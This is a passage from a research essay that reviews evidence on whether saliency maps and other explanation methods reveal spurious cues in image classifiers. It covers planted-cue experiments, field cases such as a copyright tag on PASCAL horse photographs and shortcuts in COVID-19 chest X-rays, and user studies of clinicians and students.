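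The results for clean images of other classes also call for caution. The ideal maps gave an accuracy of only 49% on these images, because a spurious and a normal model should both rely on the object there. The real maps did better than the ideal ones, so the classifier must have used something other than the evidence behind that prediction. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that learning a cue for one class can change the features a network extracts for unrelated classes. Another possibility is that the two groups of models had seen different training images, which left a trace in their gradients. In an underspecified pipeline all the models see the same images, so that trace might be missing.

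The paper's title refers to "unknown" correlations, but the classifier learned from 70 models that relied on the same cue as the test models. A developer who could produce those models would already know the cue, and could test for it by adding it to a few images and watching the predictions. Cardozo and colleagues' results show that the information needed to detect a cue is present. Finding a cue that nobody has thought of would require a classifier that still works when the cue changes, but their main experiments trained a separate classifier for each cue.

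### Better models with worse maps

If a saliency map marks the lungs, developers often take it as a sign that the model will work at another hospital, and if it marks the patient's shoulder, they suspect a spurious cue. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) originally shared this assumption and set out to test it in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

In their experiments, a cue appears with one class in training and with the opposite class in the test, so a model's test errors show whether it relies on the cue. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a model that relies entirely on a reversed cue gets 0. To judge the maps, they compared a region marked by experts with the same number of highest-scoring pixels. They calculated the overlap by dividing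 the area in both by the area in either.

Viviano and colleagues began with synthetic images that contained one or two crosses. In training, a small box was always in the bottom left corner when there was one cross, and in the bottom right when there were two. An ordinary network learned the position of the box and had an AUC of 0 once the positions were swapped. They then trained other networks with several techniques for making a model ignore everything outside a marked region. On these images, networks with better saliency maps generally performed better. The one exception was a network trained on images with shuffled background pixels, which learned to count crosses correctly even though its Integrated Gradients maps still marked the box.

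The relationship did not hold on real chest X-rays. In one task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, and in the test 90% came from the other. In the second task, they had to detect pneumonia, and the cue was the view (whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front). Ordinary networks had an AUC of 0.70 on the first task and 0.20 on the second, compared with 0.93 and 0.76 when the cue was uninformative. The table shows averages over ten seeds for four of the six training methods, with overlaps for Integrated Gradients.

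| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

ActDiff penalises a network if its internal activations change when the background is shuffled, and GradMask penalises gradients outside the marked region. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap between the network's maps and the marked region fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask's maps overlapped more with that region, particularly when Viviano and colleagues used plain gradients (0.17, compared with 0.08 for ActDiff), but its predictions were no better than guessing. Someone who chose between these networks by their maps would therefore have picked the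 one trained with GradMask, even though the one trained with ActDiff predicted better.

The overlaps on the pneumonia task are all very small, however. If the marked region covers a fraction $q$ of the image, and a map marks the same number of pixels at random, the expected overlap is roughly

$$\frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2 - q}.$$

For a region covering a tenth of the image, this is about 0.05, the same as the ordinary network's value. If the marked regions were about that size, neither the ordinary network's maps nor ActDiff's located the pneumonia, and we can't tell much from the fall from 0.05 to 0.02 about which network used better evidence.

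A low overlap with the expert's marked region also doesn't show that a map is wrong about its network. ActDiff's networks may have found useful evidence outside that region, in which case the maps were right and the region was too narrow. The networks may instead have used the lungs, in which case the maps were wrong. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but under either one, agreement with an expert was a poor guide to how well a network would generalise.

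Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small samples and large shifts, so the relationship might be stronger in other settings. They also note that a spurious cue can lie inside the marked region. For example, the view of a chest X-ray affects how both the lungs and the shoulders look, so a network can pick up the view while its map marks exactly the right place. Performance varied so much between seeds that they suggest some of their training methods left the networks underspecified. For networks trained with shuffled backgrounds, the AUC on the pneumonia task had a standard deviation of 0.16.

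In their main experiments, Viviano and colleagues tuned the training methods on validation data in which the cue was already reversed. They also ran a check that is closer to a developer's situation, using validation data with the same skew as the training data. In this check, ActDiff no longer helped on the pneumonia task (0.33, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training). On the heart task, five of the six methods had nearly the same validation AUC, between 0.96 and 0.98, but their test AUCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.74. The published results of this check don't include overlaps, so it is unknown whether the networks' maps would have revealed this difference in test performance.

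### Scoring explanations without knowing the evidence

Outside an experiment, there is usually no planted cue or expert's mask to judge an explanation by. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose a score that needs neither. They start from three principles:

- **Local contextualisation:** the best explanation may differ from one input to another.
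- **Model relativism:** the best explanation should change when a model makes similar predictions by a different mechanism.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** the score should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

Each existing score that Rawal and colleagues examined violates at least one of these principles. Some scores compare an explanation's ranking of features with the ranking of a linear model's weights. These violate model relativism because they treat a model with weights $(0.99, 0.01)$ the same as one with weights $(0.02, 0.01)$. Other scores change the features that an explanation ranks highly and measure how much the output changes. These take account of the model, but they violate on-manifold evaluation because they depend on unrealistic inputs. Rawal and colleagues argue that these scores also favour explainers that work in the same way.

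Their own score, AXE, measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output. For each person in the dataset, the software keeps only the $n$ features with the largest scores in that person's explanation. It then finds the $k$ people most similar on those features and uses the model's outputs for them to guess its output for this person. The AXE score is the share of guesses that are right.

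*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the same method, illustrates it with four clusters of points centred on $(2,2)$, $(-2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,-2)$. The model outputs 1 when $x_1$ is positive and ignores $x_2$. For the point $(2,2)$, the nearest neighbours on $x_1$ come from the two clusters on the right, where the output is always 1, so the guess is correct. The nearest neighbours on $x_2$ come from the two clusters at the top, where half the outputs are 0. An explanation that names $x_1$ therefore scores about 1, and one that names $x_2$ about 0.5.

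Rawal and colleagues then tested AXE on models for credit and criminal-justice data that made decisions from a protected attribute, such as race or gender. They built all these models to mislead explainers. In all ten settings, AXE scored the explanation that named the protected attribute higher than explanations that named a decoy. Two scores based on altering inputs failed to do so in half of their 20 comparisons.

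In these tests, explanations that named the protected attribute scored between 0.955 and 1, and explanations that named anything else scored below 0.8. Underspecification is most likely when no feature stands out like this, because two of them carry the same information. In the earlier example, $f$ reads $x_1$ and $g$ reads $x_2$, and the two features are equal for every patient in the data. A patient therefore has the same neighbours on both features, and both models give all of them the same output. Explanations that name $x_1$ and explanations that name $x_2$ all score 1 for both models, so AXE can't identify which explanation belongs to which model.

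A better choice of $n$ or $k$ would not help, because AXE uses only the data, the explanation and the model's predictions on the data. If two models make the same predictions on the data, any given explanation gets the same score for both. This limitation, which conditional SHAP shares, follows from the principle of on-manifold evaluation. That principle conflicts with model relativism for $f$ and $g$. Under model relativism, the two models should get different explanations because their mechanisms differ, but under on-manifold evaluation they should get the same one because their predictions differ only on unrealistic inputs.

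When two features are almost interchangeable, AXE scores the correct explanation only slightly higher than the wrong one. Suppose the lung shadow and the scanner mark agree for 95% of patients. With enough neighbours, an explanation of the lung model scores 1 if it lists the shadow and 0.95 if it lists the mark. But the remaining 5% are the patients for whom the lung model and the scanner model make different predictions, so comparing those predictions would reveal the difference without any explanation.

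AXE can also give a high score to an explanation that names a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose a model classifies patients as sick when the sum of their temperature and white-cell count, suitably scaled, is high. The records also contain a nurse's severity rating, which follows that sum closely but which the model doesn't use. With $n = 1$, the severity rating predicts the model's output better than either of the features it does use, so an explanation that names the rating gets the highest score. That explanation would be wrong about what the model relies on, but it would be a useful summary of which patients the model classifies as sick, which is closer to what Rawal and colleagues designed AXE to reward. Finding out whether a model uses the rating or the temperature requires changing one while keeping the other fixed, even if the resulting record doesn't match any patient in the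 data.

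## Field cases in which explanations exposed the evidence a model used

In ordinary use nobody has planted the cue, so an analyst who wants to test a model by altering its inputs has to guess what to alter. The best argument for explanations is that they have sometimes shown analysts what to alter when nobody had a guess.

### A tag on photographs of horses

For years, researchers compared image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) used it to compare two classifiers. One was a deep network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL images. The other was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that describes small patches of the image, summarises how they differ from typical patches, and applies a linear classifier to the summary. It summarises different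 areas of the picture separately, so it can learn that a pattern matters in one place and not in another.

The Fisher-vector classifier and the network were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precisions of 80.45% and 81.60%. To calculate average precision, one ranks the test images by the model's horse score, goes down the list, and at each image with a horse notes what share of the images so far have one. Average precision is roughly the average of those shares. Across all 20 classes, the network was well ahead, at 72.12% against 59.99%.

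Bach and colleagues drew heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output score and passes it back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its score $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to $z_{ij}$, the amount that input $i$ contributed to it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

If a unit has a score of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive scores of 4 and 2. In this basic form, the pixel scores add up to the model's output. For the Fisher-vector classifier, the last step spreads each patch's score evenly over its pixels, which makes the maps blurrier. To check these maps, the researchers replaced image regions with random content, starting with the highest-scoring regions. The classifier's output fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order.

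On a photograph of a horse, the network's map marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector map marked the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody seems to have noticed during the years the dataset served as a benchmark.

The maps alone would not have settled the matter, partly because the researchers used different versions of the LRP rule for the two models. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by much the same group, describes edits to the pictures that did settle it. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) When the researchers removed the tag, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed.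 When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier detected a horse. They edited only a few pictures, but they also split all the horse photographs in the test set by whether they had the tag. The Fisher-vector classifier found considerably more of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, and the network did about equally well on both.

Comparing the two models' scores class by class would have led an analyst to examine other classes, such as birds, dogs and sheep, where the gaps were largest. So attributions did separate two models that were about equally good at a task. But the models differed in design and training data, so neither was a retrained copy of the other. The Fisher-vector classifier ends in a support vector machine, so, as with Ribeiro's newsgroup classifier, retraining it on the same data would presumably change little and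 produce another tag detector.

### Sorting many maps at once

Someone had to look at the right heat map to find the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups all the heat maps for a class so that a person can inspect a few from each group.

The software shrinks every map to a 20-by-20 grid and links it to the maps most similar to it. Let $W$ be the table of links, with $w_{ij} = 1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that records how many links each map has. The matrix

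$$L = D - W$$

has one eigenvalue of exactly zero for each group of maps with no links to the rest. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the analyst looks instead for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. (The experiments used a rescaled version of $L$, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

This analysis suggested four groups among the Fisher-vector classifier's horse maps. Maps in one group marked a horse and rider, and maps in another marked hurdles and other show-jumping scenery. Maps in the other two groups marked the tag, one group in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The photographs themselves and the network's maps each formed only one group, so the four groups reflected something about the Fisher-vector classifier that was hard to see in the images.

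SpRAy also found a fault in the deep network, which had looked like the sound model of the two. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded wide photographs by repeating the pixels along their edges. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this produced plain blue bands at the top and bottom, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this. They confirmed it by filling the bands differently: random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, a random plain colour lowered it less, and sky blue less still. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplane itself, and partial reliance on the bands is probably harder to notice than complete reliance.

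SpRAy compares coarse maps by location, which suits cues in a fixed place, such as a tag in a corner or a band along an edge. A cue that moves around the picture might not form a group. Colour is harder to isolate because it occupies the same pixels as shape, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that SpRAy could separate the two. In the test, half of the handwritten zeros were coloured red, and the maps formed one group for colour and another for shape. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts SpRAy to larger collections by using the eigenvectors from its analysis to plot the maps in two dimensions.

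In another experiment, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the same pipeline to train six networks to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. During training, the LRP scores rose first on the ball, then on the paddle, and finally on the tunnels that good players dig at the sides of the wall. Gradient maps of the same networks never marked the tunnels, so an analyst who used only gradients would have missed the change of strategy. The researchers trained six networks to reduce the effect of chance on the average, but someone looking for underspecification would have wanted to know how the six differed.

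### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In 2020 many groups published networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so anything that differed between the collections predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset with 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. Their second dataset came from a single region of Spain.

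The first warning came from testing each network on the other dataset. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a thesis that includes a later version of the study, reports that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images and 0.76 on the Spanish ones. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so their advantage over guessing fell by about half, from 0.492 to 0.26. The AUC of networks trained on the Spanish data fell from 0.995 to 0.70.

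DeGrave and colleagues then used two kinds of explanation to find out why. They used Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, in this case X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The resulting maps sometimes marked the lungs, but also the edges of the image, the shoulders, the diaphragm, and the letters that label the left or right side of the body. They also used a CycleGAN, a pair of image-generating networks that learn to make a negative X-ray look positive and the reverse. It altered the lungs, the letters, and the brightness of the borders. A CycleGAN learns from the data without consulting the classifier, so its changes show only which cues were available. But when the researchers gave the altered images to the classifiers, their predictions reliably changed too.

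They then edited the suspicious regions. In one pair of X-rays, they exchanged the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, dividing them by about 280. Of 1,000 exchanges of random patches of the same size, almost none had so large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tend to be in the positive collection, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

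An external test would have been enough to reject these networks, but it would have made their remaining accuracy look more trustworthy than it was. Patients' positions also differed between the positive and negative images from Spain, so a network that relied on position would keep some of its accuracy there. DeGrave and colleagues argue that part of the 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts as well. I think this is the study's best evidence that explanations can add something to an external test.

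The fault was mostly structural. All ten network designs lost accuracy on the other dataset, as expected when the source of an image perfectly predicts its label. There is also weak evidence of underspecification. Across repeated runs on the first dataset, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.006 on held-out images and 0.04 on external ones, the same pattern that D'Amour and colleagues found. This evidence is weak because each run also divided the data differently, and an AUC near 1 has little room to vary. A more direct test would compare the maps from the runs that did best and worst in Spain.

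*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* shows that the choice of saliency map can change which evidence an explanation exposes. For the Xception network, Grad-CAM consistently marked medically relevant regions, such as the lower lungs. Finer gradient maps marked similar regions, but also heart-monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. The study describes these extra marks only as a possible sign that the network relied on shortcuts.

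### A signal spread over the whole image

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a network could use the hospital an X-ray came from as a cue for pneumonia. They pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images when tested separately.

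The pooled figure is higher because in about 73% of all pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, the sick one is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A rule that looks only at the hospital orders those pairs correctly. In another 25% or so, both patients come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those pairs right. Together, the two groups give a total of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

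To find which parts of an X-ray reveal its hospital, the researchers trained another network to recognise the hospital and drew activation maps, which are similar to Grad-CAM, on a 7-by-7 grid. The maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians use to mark the patient's side. But in NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Because the signal is so widespread, covering one region changes little, and a heat map can't narrow the signal to one place. The maps also explain the hospital network, so they don't show that the pneumonia network used the same evidence.

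The evidence about the pneumonia network comes from new training samples, which Zech and colleagues drew so that only the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals varied. When both rates were 5%, the network's AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test data and 0.732 at a third hospital system, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the pooled data and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the rise on the pooled data is hard to explain unless the network used the hospital as a cue. This is a structural failure, since a network that ignored the hospital would score worse on the pooled test.

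### Five skin-cancer classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues compared the evidence that five classifiers used to distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. The final version of the study is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and one was a reconstruction of a competition winner. The researchers decided against saliency maps, which cannot separate a mole's colour from the pattern of its pigment or show that a background is blurred.

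Instead, they trained a generative network for each classifier to alter photographs until the classifier's prediction changed. The network produced two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists, who didn't know which classifier a pair came from, examined thousands of these images and recorded how the versions in each pair differed.

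Darker pigmentation was the most frequent difference for every classifier. It nearly always pushed the prediction towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic classifier, on magnified images, which were absent from its training data. Three of the five classifiers also relied on irregular pigment networks in magnified images. The classifiers also used less reassuring evidence, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

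These findings are much easier to act on than a low correlation between two lists of SHAP scores, because a developer can change the colour balance of a photograph and see how the output changes. Each altered image is a kind of intervention, but it may change several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one. How often a difference appears also depends on what the generative network tends to alter and what dermatologists tend to notice. The five classifiers differed in design, training data and accuracy, so the study can't show whether retraining any one of them would change the evidence it uses.

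### Why published cases give no detection rate

| Case | Was the cue visible and in one place? | Did the analysts suspect it? | Did an intervention confirm it? | Underspecified or structural? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse tag | Yes | No | Yes, by removing and adding the tag | Probably structural |
| Aeroplane borders | Yes, but easy to overlook | No | Yes, by changing the borders | Unknown |
| COVID-19 | Partly: markers were, positioning less so | Yes, from how others had collected the data | Yes, by moving markers and shoulders | Mostly structural |
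| Hospital | Mostly not | Yes | Yes, by changing the training data | Structural |
| Skin cancer | Mostly not | Some of it | Partly, since several things changed at once | Unknown |

The two PASCAL cases are the most impressive, because the explanations revealed cues that nobody was looking for. Both cues stayed in a fixed part of the picture, and a person could recognise them at a glance. None of the five studies set out to compare the evidence used by equally accurate models from the same pipeline, so none tests whether attributions can reveal underspecification.

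Published cases also don't show how often explanations succeed. The detection rate is the number of cues found divided by the number present, and published cases include only some of the cues found and don't show how many were present. Ten papers could result if 200 models relied on a hidden cue and explanations exposed 5% of them, or if only 20 models did and explanations exposed half.

The available evidence suggests that people inspecting explanations miss errors often enough to matter. DeGrave notes that several groups who built COVID-19 detectors had each published between one and three saliency maps, and thinks such a brief check is unlikely to uncover errors. We know that inspection by eye missed the aeroplane borders only because SpRAy later found them.

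Analysts have also found important cues without any explanation method. DeGrave's thesis describes detectors of collapsed lungs that relied on the drains doctors insert to treat the condition. Researchers discovered this by comparing subgroups of patients. Others ran a commercial skin-cancer classifier before and after marking the skin with surgical ink, and found that it responded to the ink. Zech and colleagues looked directly at the X-rays and saw that one department's images had inverted colours.

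False alarms are missing from the record for a similar reason. If a map highlights a tag but removing the tag changes nothing, researchers usually don't publish the result. To estimate error rates fairly, they would have to choose a set of models in advance, apply explanations and independent behavioural tests to all of them, and publish every result. Planted-cue experiments come close to this, but only for cues the researchers thought to plant.

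## Whether people can spot the problem from an explanation

In most of the field cases, the people studying the heat maps were researchers who knew the explanation method well and had time to follow up anything odd. A busy doctor or developer may look at the same map and learn nothing. An explanation can fail to stop someone from using a flawed model in three ways: it may omit the cue, the reader may not recognise the cue as a problem, or the reader may recognise it and trust the model anyway. The chance that an explanation succeeds is therefore

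$$P(\text{cue shown}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{shown}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{recognised}).$$

If each step works 80% of the time, the explanation stops only about half of flawed models. Many studies measure only the reader's final decision, so a poor result does not show which step failed.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known study, from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance.

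The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow classified as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

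Before seeing the explanations, 12 students named snow or the background as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 named the cue and 3 trusted the classifier. Two students did not name the cue, so at least one of the three who trusted the classifier had named it.

The improvement may not be entirely due to LIME, because there was no comparison group. The students saw the same photographs and heard the same questions a second time, which may have helped some of them. The two mistakes also gave them a strong hint, and 12 students had worked out the answer from the predictions alone. A model from an underspecified pipeline may give no such hint. In the X-ray case, the lung model and the scanner model both classify every held-out patient correctly, so a reader would have to rely on the explanations alone.

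In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger version with separate groups. They measured whether people could predict the classifier's answers, which is harder than naming a cue. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones without seeing explanations. In the last round, people who had never seen an explanation were right 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for people who had studied Grad-CAM maps, 78.1% for occlusion and 78.0% for SmoothGrad. Another group, whose maps highlighted eye-catching parts of the photograph and were unrelated to the classifier, scored 61.4%, so the benefit did not come simply from having a map.

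This is good evidence that people can learn about a cue from a saliency map. But the conditions were again favourable, because the classifier misclassified half of the photographs. A model with 95% held-out accuracy will make no mistakes on ten random images about 60% of the time.

The maps also didn't help on a harder task, in which Colin and colleagues asked other participants to predict how an ordinary image classifier would label two species of fox. Participants did no better with any of the six methods tested than with no explanation. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps showed people where to look but not what mattered there. Across the experiments, maps helped less when the regions they marked looked similar in both classes. Standard measures of how faithfully a map describes its model did not predict whether the map would help people.

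### Readers who don't know what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people could find a cue that nobody had mentioned. Their 200 participants ranged from machine-learning researchers to people with no experience in the field, and about half had trained a model. The researchers told a random subset of participants about possible spurious cues and told the others nothing. Everyone then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

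Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influence functions or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. Influence functions estimate how much each training image affected the model's error on a given test image, and the explanation shows the training images with the largest estimated effect. The table gives the median ratings. Asterisks mark the conditions the paper reports as statistically significant.

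| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Normal model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who had not heard about possible cues did not conclusively reject the flawed model with any method. Their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, compared with 4 for those who saw no explanation. Among participants who knew about the cues, only those who saw TCAV explanations rejected the flawed model.

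The explanations may still have had some effect. With SmoothGrad, the flawed model's median rating was a point below the normal model's, whether or not participants knew about the cues. That difference might be enough to make someone investigate the model, even if not to reject it. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, since participants who knew about the cues but saw no explanation rated the flawed model a point above the normal one, which looks like noise. With influence functions, every median was 3, so these explanations may have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

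Knowing about the cue was probably not enough with SmoothGrad because saliency maps can mark a tag that the model does not use. They often did so in the planted-cue experiments, while TCAV produced no such false alarms. TCAV also scores named concepts, so readers do not have to interpret bright patches.

These results conflict less with the wolf and husky study than they first seem to. The students in the 2016 study had all studied machine learning, and the classifier's mistakes suggested that it relied on snow. Ribeiro and colleagues also asked them directly how the classifier worked, which would prompt most people to think of possible cues. Adebayo and colleagues argue that explanations have mostly worked for cues that someone already suspected. The 2016 study fits this fairly well, since almost half of the students suspected snow before they saw an explanation.

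### Doctors and a model that had learned age

In a 2023 randomised study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

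Participants diagnosed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73%. For other patients, they saw predictions from either a reasonably accurate model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The table shows how accuracy changed from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
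|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Heat maps may also add little when the model is good. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

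The biased models' maps showed the cue. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes maps that clearly marked irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as low bone density in older patients. So the clinicians either failed to recognise the problem or recognised it and followed the prediction anyway. Diagnostic accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities, and the researchers would have had to ask clinicians what they thought the map showed. Jabbour stresses how hard it is to understand what an explanation conveys, which suggests that they failed to recognise the problem. That seems plausible, since a doctor can't tell from a bright patch over the collarbone that the model is estimating the patient's age.

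*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the study to argue that developers should rely on verification instead of explanations. The study shows that a heat map is a poor safeguard for someone making a diagnosis. It is weaker evidence about developers, who can compare maps from hundreds of patients and might notice that the model keeps marking bones.

Other research suggests that people may still rely on a model after recognising a problem with it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it in practice. If that is common, asking people whether they trust a model, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, will overstate how much an explanation changes what they do.

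People can also trust a model too little. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of AI second opinions in which ignoring the AI was a more common and more serious failure than over-reliance. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists complained that a muscle-disease model's saliency maps were too broad or marked the wrong places. Five fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Their distrust may have been justified, but a model that predicts well can also produce a poor map, as on the pneumonia task of Viviano and colleagues. Rejecting every model with an odd-looking map would therefore rule out some good models along with some bad ones.

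### Comparing two models

These studies mostly ask people to judge one model at a time. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) distinguishes this task from choosing between two models with similar validation performance, only one of which has a fault. The second task is closer to looking for underspecification. It is also easier in one respect, because a reader who would struggle to say how bright a hospital tag should be on a single map might still notice that it is much brighter on one model's map than on the other's.

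A comparison won't expose a structural failure, because both models share it. Differences between maps may also mislead a reader when they come only from the random seed. Asking people which model is better tells them that one is better, which a developer would not know.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could use explanations to tell which of two newsgroup classifiers would generalise better. The first was their original classifier, which relied on words from message headers. They trained the second after removing many of the words that would not generalise. The original was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about atheism and Christianity (57.3% against 69.0%). Participants recruited online saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and were good at choosing the right one. They needed no knowledge of machine learning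 to see that "Posting" has little to do with atheism. However, the two classifiers were trained on different data, so the study didn't test whether people can distinguish copies of a model retrained on the same data.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, came closer by using only photographs on which three image classifiers gave the same answer. The classifiers' accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. Sixty participants had to pick the most accurate one using only the explanations. They then either discussed the explanations with a chatbot or spent 15 minutes studying them by themselves, and tried again. The table shows the share of correct choices for all participants before this session, and afterwards for those who used the researchers' own chatbot. Guessing would give 33%.

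| Explanation | Before, all participants | After using the researchers' chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 79% | 92% |
| SHAP | 47% | 80% |
| LIME | 36% | 52% |
| Integrated Gradients | 21% | 44% |

Studying the explanations alone made almost no difference. The gains with the chatbot suggest that some readers fail because they don't understand the method, and that teaching can help. The figures are rough, since only five people used that chatbot with each type of explanation. Participants also trusted Integrated Gradients more after talking with the chatbot, although they still chose the wrong classifier more than half the time.

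The high scores for Grad-CAM do not show that people could use it to find a flawed model in practice. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test whether people understood the explanations, so they selected photographs where the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations. Anyone who picked the most sensible-looking map would usually be right. That rule can fail with real models, as it did on the pneumonia task.

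People may follow the rule anyway because of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already believe. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) examined this with models that answer questions about a text. Two gradient-based methods helped participants in the usual tests, but the conclusions about which method performed best changed when the researchers added conditions to control for the bias.

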